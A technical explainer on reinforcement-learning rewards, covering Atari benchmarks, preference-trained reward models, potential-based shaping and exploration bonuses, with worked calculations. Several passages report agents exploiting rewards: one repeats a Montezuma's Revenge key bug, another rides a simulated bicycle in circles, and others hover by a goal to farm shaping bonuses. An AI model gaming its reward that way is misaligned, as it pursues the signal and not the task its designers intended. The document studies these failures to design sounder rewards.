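# Dense auxiliary rewards, sparse environment rewards and the measurement of reward-model quality

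## Rewards, returns and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The agent learns slowly when the reward comes rarely, so researchers often supplement or replace it with a dense reward, which gives feedback at almost every step. A dense reward can come from a reward model, a learned function that predicts how much reward a state, an action or a finished piece of behaviour deserves. In some experiments, an agent trained on a dense learned reward achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on that score alone. It is unclear whether the reward model in such cases captured the aim of the game, or gave frequent hints that suited one learning algorithm while misjudging most of the behaviour the agent never tried.

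### States, actions and returns

The Atari game Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to knock a ball into a wall of bricks, illustrates the basic terms. At each time step t, the environment is in a *state* sₜ, a full description of the situation that includes the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's motion and the remaining bricks. The agent chooses an *action* aₜ from a fixed set, which in Breakout is do nothing, serve the ball, move right or move left. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ and returns a *reward* rₜ₊₁, a single number. A *policy*, written π(a | s), specifies how the agent plays by giving the probability that it takes action a in state s. An *episode* is one complete run, s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, a₁, r₂, …, sₙ, from the reset to an ending such as the loss of the last life.

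The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and fixes how fast later rewards lose weight: each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from step t onward, with those weights:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 0.37 of a point now, and one that arrives 500 steps later counts for less than 0.01. The usual goal of training is a policy with the highest expected return.

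The *value function* is the return the agent can expect on average from state s if it follows its policy from there on:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The *action value* is the same average when the agent first takes action a and only then follows its policy:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The *advantage* is the difference between the two, and it measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average from that state:

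A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the ball is dropping to the left, the action values are 10 for moving left and 6 for moving right, and the policy picks each action half the time. The state's value is then 8, and the advantages are +2 for moving left and −2 for moving right. An optimal policy always takes the best action, so the state's value under that policy equals the value of that action. The optimal advantage is therefore zero for the best action and negative for the others.

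*An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) defines return and value in this way. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) differs slightly, using "return" to mean the expected value of the sum.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Much of the evidence about dense rewards comes from old video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a free software layer around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The software gives the agent the game screen, accepts one of 18 joystick actions, detects the end of the game and reads the score. The reward at each step is typically the change in score since the previous frame. Part of the software's appeal was that other people had made the games, so experimenters could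 not design tasks to suit a favoured method. The Arcade Learning Environment became by far the most used benchmark in reinforcement learning, according to a count in *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023).

Games are useful for research on reward models because an experimenter can hide the score from the agent, train the agent on a learned reward, and then grade it by the score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained Atari agents from comparisons of short clips. They also used the score to simulate a human judge, by automatically preferring whichever clip had earned more points, and to train an ordinary agent for comparison. The method is meant for tasks where nobody can write the reward down, and in those tasks researchers can only watch the agent and judge whether it does what they wanted.

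The *environment reward* is the reward the task supplies. The *true reward* is the function that defines success in an experiment and is used to evaluate the agent. In Atari studies, the game's points are both, even when the agent trains on something else.

The points are still an imperfect standard. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) observed that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would see as the main goal. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) documents a case in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and locked doors. If the agent carries a key, jumps left from a certain rope and touches the platform where a skull patrols, a bug consumes the key and gives a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the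 agent can repeat this indefinitely without leaving the level. It then earns a high true reward in the technical sense without playing the game as its designers intended.

The score also differs from the quantity that agents maximise. Machado and colleagues point out that the score is a plain sum of rewards over the episode, whereas most agents train on the discounted sum because this tends to produce better scores. Many agents also keep only the sign of each reward, so a brick worth seven points and a brick worth one point count the same in training. Even without a reward model, then, the reward an agent learns from is often an engineering choice.

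### Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing

In Breakout, the player scores by destroying bricks, and the points depend on each brick's colour, according to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page in the current Arcade Learning Environment documentation. Even clumsy play breaks a few bricks, so the agent soon has something to learn from. A *dense reward* in the strict sense gives informative feedback on most steps. Breakout's reward is somewhat less dense than that, since many steps pass between bricks, but it is near the dense end of the range. The same is true of most Atari games. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) attributes the good results of most algorithms on Atari to the games' frequent rewards.

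Montezuma's Revenge is the standard example of a *sparse reward*, one that is zero on almost every step. The first points come from a key in the first room. To reach it, the agent must climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so if random play managed each of the five one time in ten, it would reach the key once in 100,000 attempts. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, report that random play actually finds about one reward every half a million steps. More generally, if the first reward requires a precise sequence of N actions, the time that random play needs to find it grows exponentially with N.

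Catacora Ocana and colleagues explain why this stalls learning altogether. If every reward so far has been zero, the expected return looks the same whatever the agent does. The agent has no reason to favour one action over another, so it keeps acting at random, which is the behaviour that fails to find the reward. DQN, the DeepMind system that reached human level on many Atari games in 2015, never scored above zero on this game during its training. Agents have long since learned to play it, but Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, still place it among the most challenging Atari games and report some of their agent's largest gains there.

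Skiing is difficult for a different reason, because part of its feedback is a *delayed reward*, one that arrives long after the actions that earned it. The player steers downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the run's time. According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021), the game gives a small penalty at every step for the time that passes, and adds the penalties for missed gates in one lump at the finish. The feedback about speed is therefore dense, while the feedback about gates is delayed. A near-optimal run lasts about 500 steps, so the penalty for missing a gate near the top arrives hundreds of actions later. Accounts of the game often describe it less exactly as giving a reward only at the end, as Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) do in *Agent57*.

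The difficulty in Skiing is credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a later outcome, rather than finding rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away keeps less than one per cent of its weight at the start of the run. A low γ also encourages the agent to ski slowly, because delaying the gate penalties shrinks their discounted value. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* reports that raising γ to about 0.9998 let a fairly simple agent beat every score then known for the game, with less than 0.1 per cent of the computation used by *Agent57*. The comparison was not quite fair, because γ was tuned for this one game. The example is still a useful warning for what follows, because the scores depended heavily on the learner even though both agents had the same game rewards.

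The timing of a reward is separate from its content. *Read and Reap the Rewards* includes versions of Tennis, Breakout and Pac-Man that award all points at the end of the game. These versions are harder to learn than the originals, even though any given playthrough earns the same total.

### Three uses of a reward model

A reward model can *replace* the environment reward, so that the agent trains only on the model's output. Christiano and colleagues did this with human judgements. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) did it in the game Skiing with a signal learned from the game itself, an estimate of how much each state contributes to later rewards. Its best-performing version ignored the game's own rewards when training the policy. When a learned reward replaces the environment reward, any mistake in it becomes part of the agent's objective.

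The second use is to *add* the model's output to the environment reward, as an *auxiliary reward*. Yu and colleagues give the common form as a weighted sum:

r = λ · r_aux + (1 − λ) · r_env

Here λ lies between 0 and 1, and λ = 1 means full replacement. They call the two terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". An auxiliary reward need not come from a reward model. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, for example, gave their agent a bonus for reaching novel situations, regardless of what those situations were worth in the game. The agent learned 32 policies that weighted the bonus differently, and a separate mechanism chose among them by the game score they earned. Adding a reward can change which policy is best. The well-known exception is potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state.

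A reward model can also *score finished behaviour*, giving one score to a whole episode or answer. That score can be used to pick the best of several attempts, or to train a policy with a single reward at the end. For these uses, the model needs to give better attempts higher scores, but it doesn't need to provide step-by-step guidance.

All three uses require some *fidelity*, but not equally. Fidelity is the degree to which a reward model ranks behaviour as the true reward does, including behaviour the agent has not yet shown. An auxiliary reward with low fidelity can still help if it leads the agent to states where the environment reward can guide its learning. A model that replaces the environment reward needs higher fidelity, because there is no environment reward to correct its errors.

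### Fitting a reward model to preferences

People find it hard to put a number on a second of game play and much easier to say which of two clips is better. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed their judges pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and recorded which one they preferred. To turn such choices into a reward function they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from paired comparisons. The reward model assigns a reward to every step of a clip. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of those rewards over the two clips. The predicted probability that a judge prefers clip 1 is

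P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the summed rewards are 2 and 1, the probability is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. If the sums are equal, it is 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the judge chose clip 1 and about 1.31 if the judge chose clip 2. A surprising choice therefore leads to a larger adjustment, which raises the rewards in the preferred clip and lowers those in the other. Judges make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10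 per cent chance that a judge answers at random, which would lower the probability of 0.73 to about 0.71.

The formula depends only on the difference between the sums, so rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73. When clips are of equal length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. This matters when an agent trains on the learned rewards, because in a game of variable length a small positive reward per step encourages the agent to stay alive, while a small negative one encourages it to end the game quickly. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by rescaling the learned rewards to an average of zero. A single comparison also constrains only the total for each clip, so it doesn't determine which step deserved the credit.

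People may judge clips by summed optimal advantage rather than summed reward. Yu and colleagues describe this alternative, which Knox and co-workers proposed in 2022. Under it, a judge favours the clip with the better decisions, even if the other clip collected more reward. There is some evidence that this predicts real choices better.

### The same parts in language-model training

In language-model training, a *prompt* is the text the model receives and a *completion* is the text it produces. The state is the prompt plus the completion so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), the policy is the language model itself, and an episode is one completion. The reward often arrives only when the completion is finished. In mathematics, it can come from a *verifier*, such as a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs a formal proof checker. For qualities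 that a program can't check, such as helpfulness, developers use a reward model. For InstructGPT (2022), which Yu and colleagues take as their main example, OpenAI fitted a reward model to human rankings of responses and then trained the language model to score well on it. Training commonly uses a *policy gradient* method, which changes the language model's parameters to make tokens with a positive estimated advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. As in Skiing, a single reward at the end of a thousand-token completion doesn't show which tokens earned it.

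## How reward shaping speeds learning and when it changes the goal

*Reward shaping* adds an auxiliary reward to help an agent find the environment's reward, which is hard in Montezuma's Revenge, and identify the actions that earned it, which is hard in Skiing. The agent may instead learn to collect the added reward and neglect the task. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that removes this risk in principle, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged however poorly the added reward is chosen, though it does not guarantee faster learning.

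### Finding a reward and crediting the right action

Suppose a task consists of N choices in a row, each between two buttons. The correct button moves the agent one position forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and only the Nth correct press in a row earns a reward. An agent that presses at random needs 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 presses on average. To see why, write E(N) for this average. The agent must first get N − 1 presses right in a row, which takes E(N − 1) presses, and then press once more. Half the time that press is wrong and the agent starts again:

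E(N) = E(N − 1) + 1 + ½E(N), so E(N) = 2E(N − 1) + 2

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives an average of 2, 6, 14 and 30 presses for N = 1 to 4, and about 2.1 million for N = 20.

If the agent gets a small reward for every correct press and remembers which button earned it, it makes at most one mistake at each position, and the chance of that mistake is one half. A mistake after k correct presses adds k + 1 presses: the wrong press itself and the k presses needed to return to the same position. The average number of presses needed to reach the first success falls to N + N(N + 1)/4, which is 9 for N = 4 and 125 for N = 20.

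The second difficulty begins once the agent has found the reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of every action value and after each step moves the estimate for the chosen action towards

r + γ · (highest estimated action value in the next state)

If all estimates start at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for the final press, because every earlier press led to a position whose estimated value was still zero. Later attempts extend this change back one position at a time, and the agent still plays at random in the positions it has not reached. With a reward for each correct press, the estimates at every position start to change on the first visit.

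An exploration bonus mainly helps the agent find the environment's reward. A reward for progress towards the goal can also help the agent learn which actions led to it, if the designer knows what counts as progress.

### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping begins with a function Φ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to every state. The potential is usually a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

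F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent thus receives the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. If it later returns to the first state, it loses what it gained.

The proof that this preserves the optimal policies is short. In an episode, the shaping reward at step t counts towards the return with weight γᵗ. The first three weighted rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

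γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. Shaping therefore subtracts the same constant from the return of every episode that starts in s₀, so it cannot change which policy is best.

The same cancellation works from any later state, and it gives the action values under shaping:

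Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) points out that this reduction is the same under any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal. The state's value also falls by Φ(s), so the advantage of every action is unchanged.

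The proof depends on the potential being zero at the end of the episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample in which an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the starting state has a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original rewards of 0 and 100.

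Grześ applies the same rule to episodes that a time limit cuts off. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) instead keeps the ordinary potential at its limit of 324 steps. With γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential, so it can only slightly change how two policies compare.

The classical theorem also assumes a fixed potential, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) includes this condition in its statement of the guarantee. If Φ(s) changes between the agent's arrival in a state and its departure, the shaping terms may no longer cancel. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to changing potentials, provided that the shaping reward subtracts on departure the same value it added on arrival, even if the potential has since changed. The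 algebra also requires that Φ not depend on the action about to be taken and that the shaping formula use the agent's discount factor.

Potential-based shaping is the only form of auxiliary reward that can guarantee unchanged optimal policies without knowledge of the environment's transitions and rewards, according to Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Other forms can still be harmless in a particular task. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, in the undiscounted case, the shaping rewards around any loop of states must add up to zero, or the agent could gain or lose reward by going round the loop.

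### The best potential in a five-state corridor

A corridor with states numbered 0 to 4 shows what an ideal potential does. The agent moves one state left or right at each step, except in state 0, where it can only move right. Entering state 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other steps give 0, and γ is 0.9.

The optimal value of a state is the return from walking straight to the goal. It is 1 in state 3, where the next step earns the reward, and is multiplied by 0.9 for each state further back. Ng, Harada and Russell described this value as an especially good potential. With it, a step left from state 3 to state 2 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, and a step right from state 2 to state 3 earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. On the last step, the shaping reward is −1, which cancels the environment reward of 1.

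| State | Potential (optimal value) | Shaped reward for a step right | Shaped reward for a step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0 | not possible |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |

Every correct step now earns a reward of zero, and every mistake immediately earns a negative reward. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because the reward for a single step shows whether that step was right.

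When the potential is the optimal value function V*, the shaped reward is r + γV*(s′) − V*(s). The first two terms sum to the optimal action value Q*(s, a), so the shaped reward equals the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). In a stochastic environment, this equality holds on average over the possible next states.

A designer who already knew V* would have no need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate of V*. Klassen describes one from the 1999 experiments, for a grid in which a move succeeded 80 per cent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. Dividing the number of grid steps to the goal by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the moves still needed, and the potential was minus that estimate.

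### Bonuses that reward going in circles

A more natural idea for the corridor is a bonus of 0.3 for every step right, with no charge for going back. Consider the agent in state 3. If it finishes, it collects 1 + 0.3 = 1.30 and the episode ends. If it steps left and right forever, it earns nothing on the first step, 0.3 on the second, nothing on the third, and so on. The discounted total is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.9³ × 0.3 + 0.9⁵ × 0.3 + … = 0.27 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.42

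An agent that maximises this reward never finishes, because hovering beside the goal is worth more than reaching it. A smaller bonus would be safe, but the safe size depends on the discount factor. Hovering is worth more than finishing if the bonus is above about 0.27 when γ is 0.9, or above about 0.021 when γ is 0.99. The threshold is lower at a higher γ because the agent gives more weight to later rounds of the loop.

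This happened when Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, an early experiment, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded riding towards the goal but did not punish riding away from it. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The agent was rewarded on the part of each circle that approached the goal and was not punished on the rest.

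Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus of the same kind on two small navigation tasks. The agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the single gap in a line of wall or lava, and it saw only the squares near it. They trained the agent with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. The agent received a bonus for any reduction in its straight-line distance to the goal and no penalty for any increase. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned either task.

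A trip back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and yields a bonus of at most 0.118. Repeating it forever with γ = 0.99 gives a discounted return of up to about 2.0, while reaching the goal gives at most 1 in environment reward. In episodes that ran out of time, the agents collected about 11 points of bonus. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the same distance as a potential, agents collected between 2.05 and 2.50 points in such episodes, and most of the agents learned. Both versions measured progress in the same way, so the first version failed because it did not penalize moving away.

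### Learning the optimal advantage from preferences

A learned reward model can become a shaped reward without anyone intending it. Christiano and colleagues, for example, suspected that their human judges had in effect shaped the reward in the racing game Enduro. The usual method of fitting a reward model assumes that people judge clips by summed reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) ask what reward model this method produces if people instead judge clips by regret. Regret is the return lost through the decisions in a clip, and it equals the negative of the sum of the clip's optimal advantages.

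Their example compares a pair of two-step clips from a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches its destination. Both clips have a summed reward of −2. In the first, the agent takes two steps along the best route, so its regret is 0. In the second, it ends two steps further from the destination than it began. It has used two steps and needs two more to get back to its starting distance, so its regret is 4. A judge who compares summed rewards would choose between the clips at random, while one who compares regret would choose the first with a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 98 per cent. Most people would presumably choose the first clip too.

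The fitting procedure searches for any function whose sums over the clips explain the judges' choices. If those choices follow the optimal advantages, the fitted function approaches the optimal advantage function, even though the developers call it a reward. In the corridor, a clip from state 1 to state 3 and a clip from state 3 to state 1 both earn zero environment reward, but judges who go by regret will tend to prefer the first. To match their choices, the reward model has to learn the penalties of 0.19 and 0.171 for the two steps to the left.

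Training on this function might seem to be a serious mistake, since the agent adds up advantages as though they were rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that the exact optimal advantage does no such harm. Their theorem covers any reward function whose highest value in every state is zero. The optimal policies for such a function are exactly those that always choose an action with the highest immediate reward. No reward is positive, so no return can exceed zero. Some action in every state earns zero, so the agent can achieve a return of zero from anywhere. The optimal value of every state is therefore zero, and the optimal value of an action is

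Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · 0 = r(s, a)

The optimal advantage meets the condition by definition, since the best action in any state has an advantage of zero. The action with the highest advantage is also the best action under the true reward, so the optimal policies are the same. The discount factor used in this further training doesn't change those policies, because the best possible future return is always zero.

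This result helps explain why preference learning often works well even though its assumption about human judgement is doubtful. It also makes it harder to define a faithful reward model. A function that assigns −0.19 to a step where the true reward is zero looks inaccurate when its values are compared with the true rewards, but it ranks the policies correctly. For this reason, some measures of the distance between reward functions ignore shaping.

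A learned advantage has a narrower guarantee than potential-based shaping. Suppose someone adds a shortcut from state 0 to state 4. From state 1, stepping left and taking the shortcut now returns 0.9, while walking right returns 0.81. If the agent still receives the environment reward plus shaping from the old potential, its reward for taking the shortcut is 1 − 0.729 = 0.271. The total for going left is then −0.154 + 0.9 × 0.271, or about 0.09, which is correctly higher than the zero for going right. A reward model that has only memorised the old advantages still gives −0.154 for the step left, and it has no data on the shortcut.

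Estimation errors can change the agent's behavior even when the environment stays the same. Preferences don't determine the reward's zero point, so the highest learned value in a state may not be zero. Suppose the learned function for the corridor is 0.15 too high everywhere. Finishing from state 3 then earns 0.15, while stepping left and right forever earns −0.04 and 0.15 alternately, for a discounted value of 0.50. The agent therefore steps back and forth again instead of finishing, even though the error doesn't change the reward model's predicted preferences between clips of equal length.

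Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 90 small grid worlds, training on various numbers of simulated preferences for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run they compared two ways of using the learned function. One treated it as a reward and planned ahead to maximise the sum, while the other took the action with the highest learned value in each state. They predicted that the result would depend on which loop, or path back to its own starting state, had the highest total reward under the learned function. If that total is positive, an agent that plans ahead never finishes, which is the right behaviour only if the task is best continued forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent always heads for an ending, which suits a task with a goal but not one that is best continued forever. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and 73 of those matched the prediction.

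The simplest remedy is to choose the action with the highest learned value, without planning. Another is to let some training clips run past the end of the episode, with zero reward for each extra step. In 30 grid worlds, such clips moved the highest learned value in each state closer to zero, though not all the way.

The learned advantage function sped up training where the errors were small. In 100 grid worlds, Q-learning needed less experience with an advantage function learned from 100,000 noiseless preferences than with the true reward, and even less with the exact advantage function. In all of these experiments, a program generated the preferences according to the regret model, so the results show what would happen if people judged by regret but don't test whether they do.

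Knox and colleagues apply the same reading to chatbots. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT trained the language model to maximise the reward model's score for each response, without adding the scores from later turns of the conversation. If the score is a reward, this sets the discount factor γ to zero, and nothing in the method justifies that choice. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes the response's effect on later turns, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct.

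### How much experience shaping saves

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) provides a theory of how much experience a good hint can save. In the worst case, even a careful exploration strategy has to visit every state at least once, because the reward could be anywhere. A hint makes some of those visits unnecessary. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal lies to the right, a hint that rules out the left half leaves only half the states to search.

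The hint in their analysis is an estimate Ṽ of the optimal value of each state. A number β, at least 1, describes its quality: the true optimal value V*(s) is never more than βṼ(s). With β = 1.5, for example, the estimate can be as low as two thirds of the true value. Their algorithm modifies UCBVI, a method that gives the agent a bonus for trying actions it has rarely taken. It uses the hint in two ways:

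- It makes the exploration bonus roughly proportional to Ṽ divided by the square root of the number of visits, so the agent spends less effort on states that the hint rates poorly.
- It caps the estimated value of each state at βṼ. If even the capped estimate makes an action look worse than an alternative, the agent soon stops taking that action, and it also stops visiting any states that it could reach only in that way.

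Gupta and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total regret, here the true return lost over all T episodes of training. Without logarithmic factors, its main term is

H · βṼ_max · √(S · A · T)

H is the number of steps in an episode, Ṽ_max is the highest value that the hint gives to any state, A is the number of actions, and S is the number of states that the hint does not rule out. In the comparable limit without a hint, S counts all the states and a second factor of H replaces βṼ_max. The average loss per episode shrinks with the square root of S/T, so for this term, halving the number of states to search halves the number of episodes needed for the same average loss. Replacing H with βṼ_max can save more. If an episode lasts 100 steps but the agent can earn at most 1 in total, a factor of 100 becomes a factor of at most β.

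These are upper limits, so learning without a hint may be faster than the formula's worst case. Simulations in small mazes agreed with the general pattern. The agent that used the hint in both ways usually accumulated the least regret. The gain was large when the agent started between two corridors and only one led to the goal, and small in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Poor hints did the most damage in mazes with few routes to the goal. Gupta and colleagues made the hints by distorting the true optimal values, so the simulations show how much it helps to know roughly the right answer, but not how a designer would find it.

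Their algorithm also keeps the original goal but, unlike potential-based shaping, doesn't make the hint a permanent part of the reward. The hint affects only the exploration bonus, which fades with repeated visits, and a cap that never falls below the true value if β is large enough.

Potential-based shaping speeds learning by using the potential as a first guess at the action values, which later experience corrects. Wiewiora proved this equivalence in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), showing that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that has no shaping rewards but starts with its action values raised by the potential.

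The benefit then depends on the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko trained Q-learning agents on a 25 × 25 grid with the optimal value as the potential, the best hint available. Agents whose estimates started at 0 soon learned the route, but those starting at 1 or −1 had not settled on it after 100,000 training steps. In this set-up, every correct action earns a shaped reward of zero. If the estimates start well above zero, even correct actions earn less than the agent expects, so it keeps trying others. If they start well below zero, the agent may settle on whichever mediocre action it tried first. Adding a suitable constant to the potential of all non-final states can correct the mismatch, but it can also make the final step look too good or too bad.

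Khabibullaev and Dandekar found similar limits with PPO. In the lava task, a potential based on the shortest safe path raised the success rate, averaged over training, from 0.56 to 0.84. A potential based on straight-line distance gave 0.45, which was not reliably different from the rate without shaping. The straight line often pointed across the lava, while the shortest safe path went through the gap.

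Shaping also made the agents die more often early in training. In the first 500,000 steps, 22 per cent of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 29 per cent with the shortest-path potential, and 53 per cent with the straight-line potential. This happened because final states have a potential of zero, while the other potentials in this experiment were negative and rose towards zero at the goal. Stepping into lava halfway along the route therefore raised the potential straight to zero, an immediate gain of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gained about 0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over an episode however it ends, so dying is never the best policy, but an untrained agent has not yet learned this and responds to the immediate gain.

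In the easier task with walls, the shortest-path potential sometimes hurt learning. When the agents saw only a 5 × 5 area, 3 of 10 never learned with it, while all 10 learned without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried shifting the potential by a constant, but 2 of 10 agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown. *Policy invariance* thus concerns the best policy for a given reward, which an agent with limited training may never reach. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount by steering exploration away from the useful states.

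### Newer methods that preserve the optimal policies

Much recent work keeps the 1999 formula and looks for better ways to obtain potentials. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to help estimate how close a state is to the goal, and it improves the potential during training. The formula suits such estimates because errors in them can slow learning but cannot change which policy is optimal. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) derives a potential from a learned measure of how differently two states behave, and uses it to direct exploration.

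Researchers have also tried to stop existing exploration bonuses from changing the goal. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping gradually reduces the bonus so that it no longer affects the policy by the end of training. Generalized Reward Matching adjusts any exploration bonus so that the optimal policies stay the same. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) tested Generalized Reward Matching on five small grid games, with ten runs for each combination of game and bonus. In a game where the agent must fetch a key to open a door, agents succeeded soonest with a bonus for rarely visited states and took longer with the adjusted version. In a larger version of the game, agents without a bonus never learned, while those with the plain bonus succeeded in 4 of 10 runs and those with the adjusted bonus in 6. In a game with four connected rooms, most bonuses lowered the average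 reward, whether adjusted or not. With so few runs, these results do not settle whether preserving the optimal policies slows learning.

Other methods drop the formula to allow more freedom in designing the auxiliary reward. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024) trained a second agent to produce an auxiliary reward for the first. The second agent is trained to maximize the environment reward, so training favors auxiliary rewards that help the first agent. They report faster learning on simulated robot tasks that give a reward only for success, but they had no formal proof that the two agents converge together.

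Language models can also write reward functions as code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards do not follow the potential-based form, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. An agent cannot collect a one-time milestone bonus repeatedly, though the bonus may still change which route it prefers. A bonus at every step is riskier because the agent can get more reward by prolonging the episode than by finishing the task.

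## Dense rewards that do not describe the task

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching states that are new to it. Unlike most of the auxiliary rewards described so far, it contains no guess about what counts as progress towards the goal, and researchers can compute it the same way for a game about keys and doors as for a game about breaking bricks. Agents have still scored far higher with such a bonus on a few games, so a dense reward can help an agent succeed at a task that the reward does not describe.

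### How the bonuses measure novelty

The agent trains on the environment reward plus the bonus times a weight β.

The simplest bonus uses a count of visits to each state. If the agent has visited state s a total of N(s) times, it receives 1/√N(s), which is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, and approaches zero with further visits.

Plain counting fails on Atari because a screen rarely recurs exactly, so almost every count would stay at 1. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and co-workers introduced *pseudo-counts*, which let similar screens share a count. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, give the calculation. A statistical model, trained on all the screens so far, assigns the current screen a probability ρ. The model then trains on that screen once more, and the probability rises to ρ′. With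 ordinary counts, N visits in n steps would give ρ = N/n before the update and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1) after it. Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 1.9 and the bonus is 0.72. If it rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus is 0.07. The bonus is small for a familiar screen because seeing it again barely changes the model.

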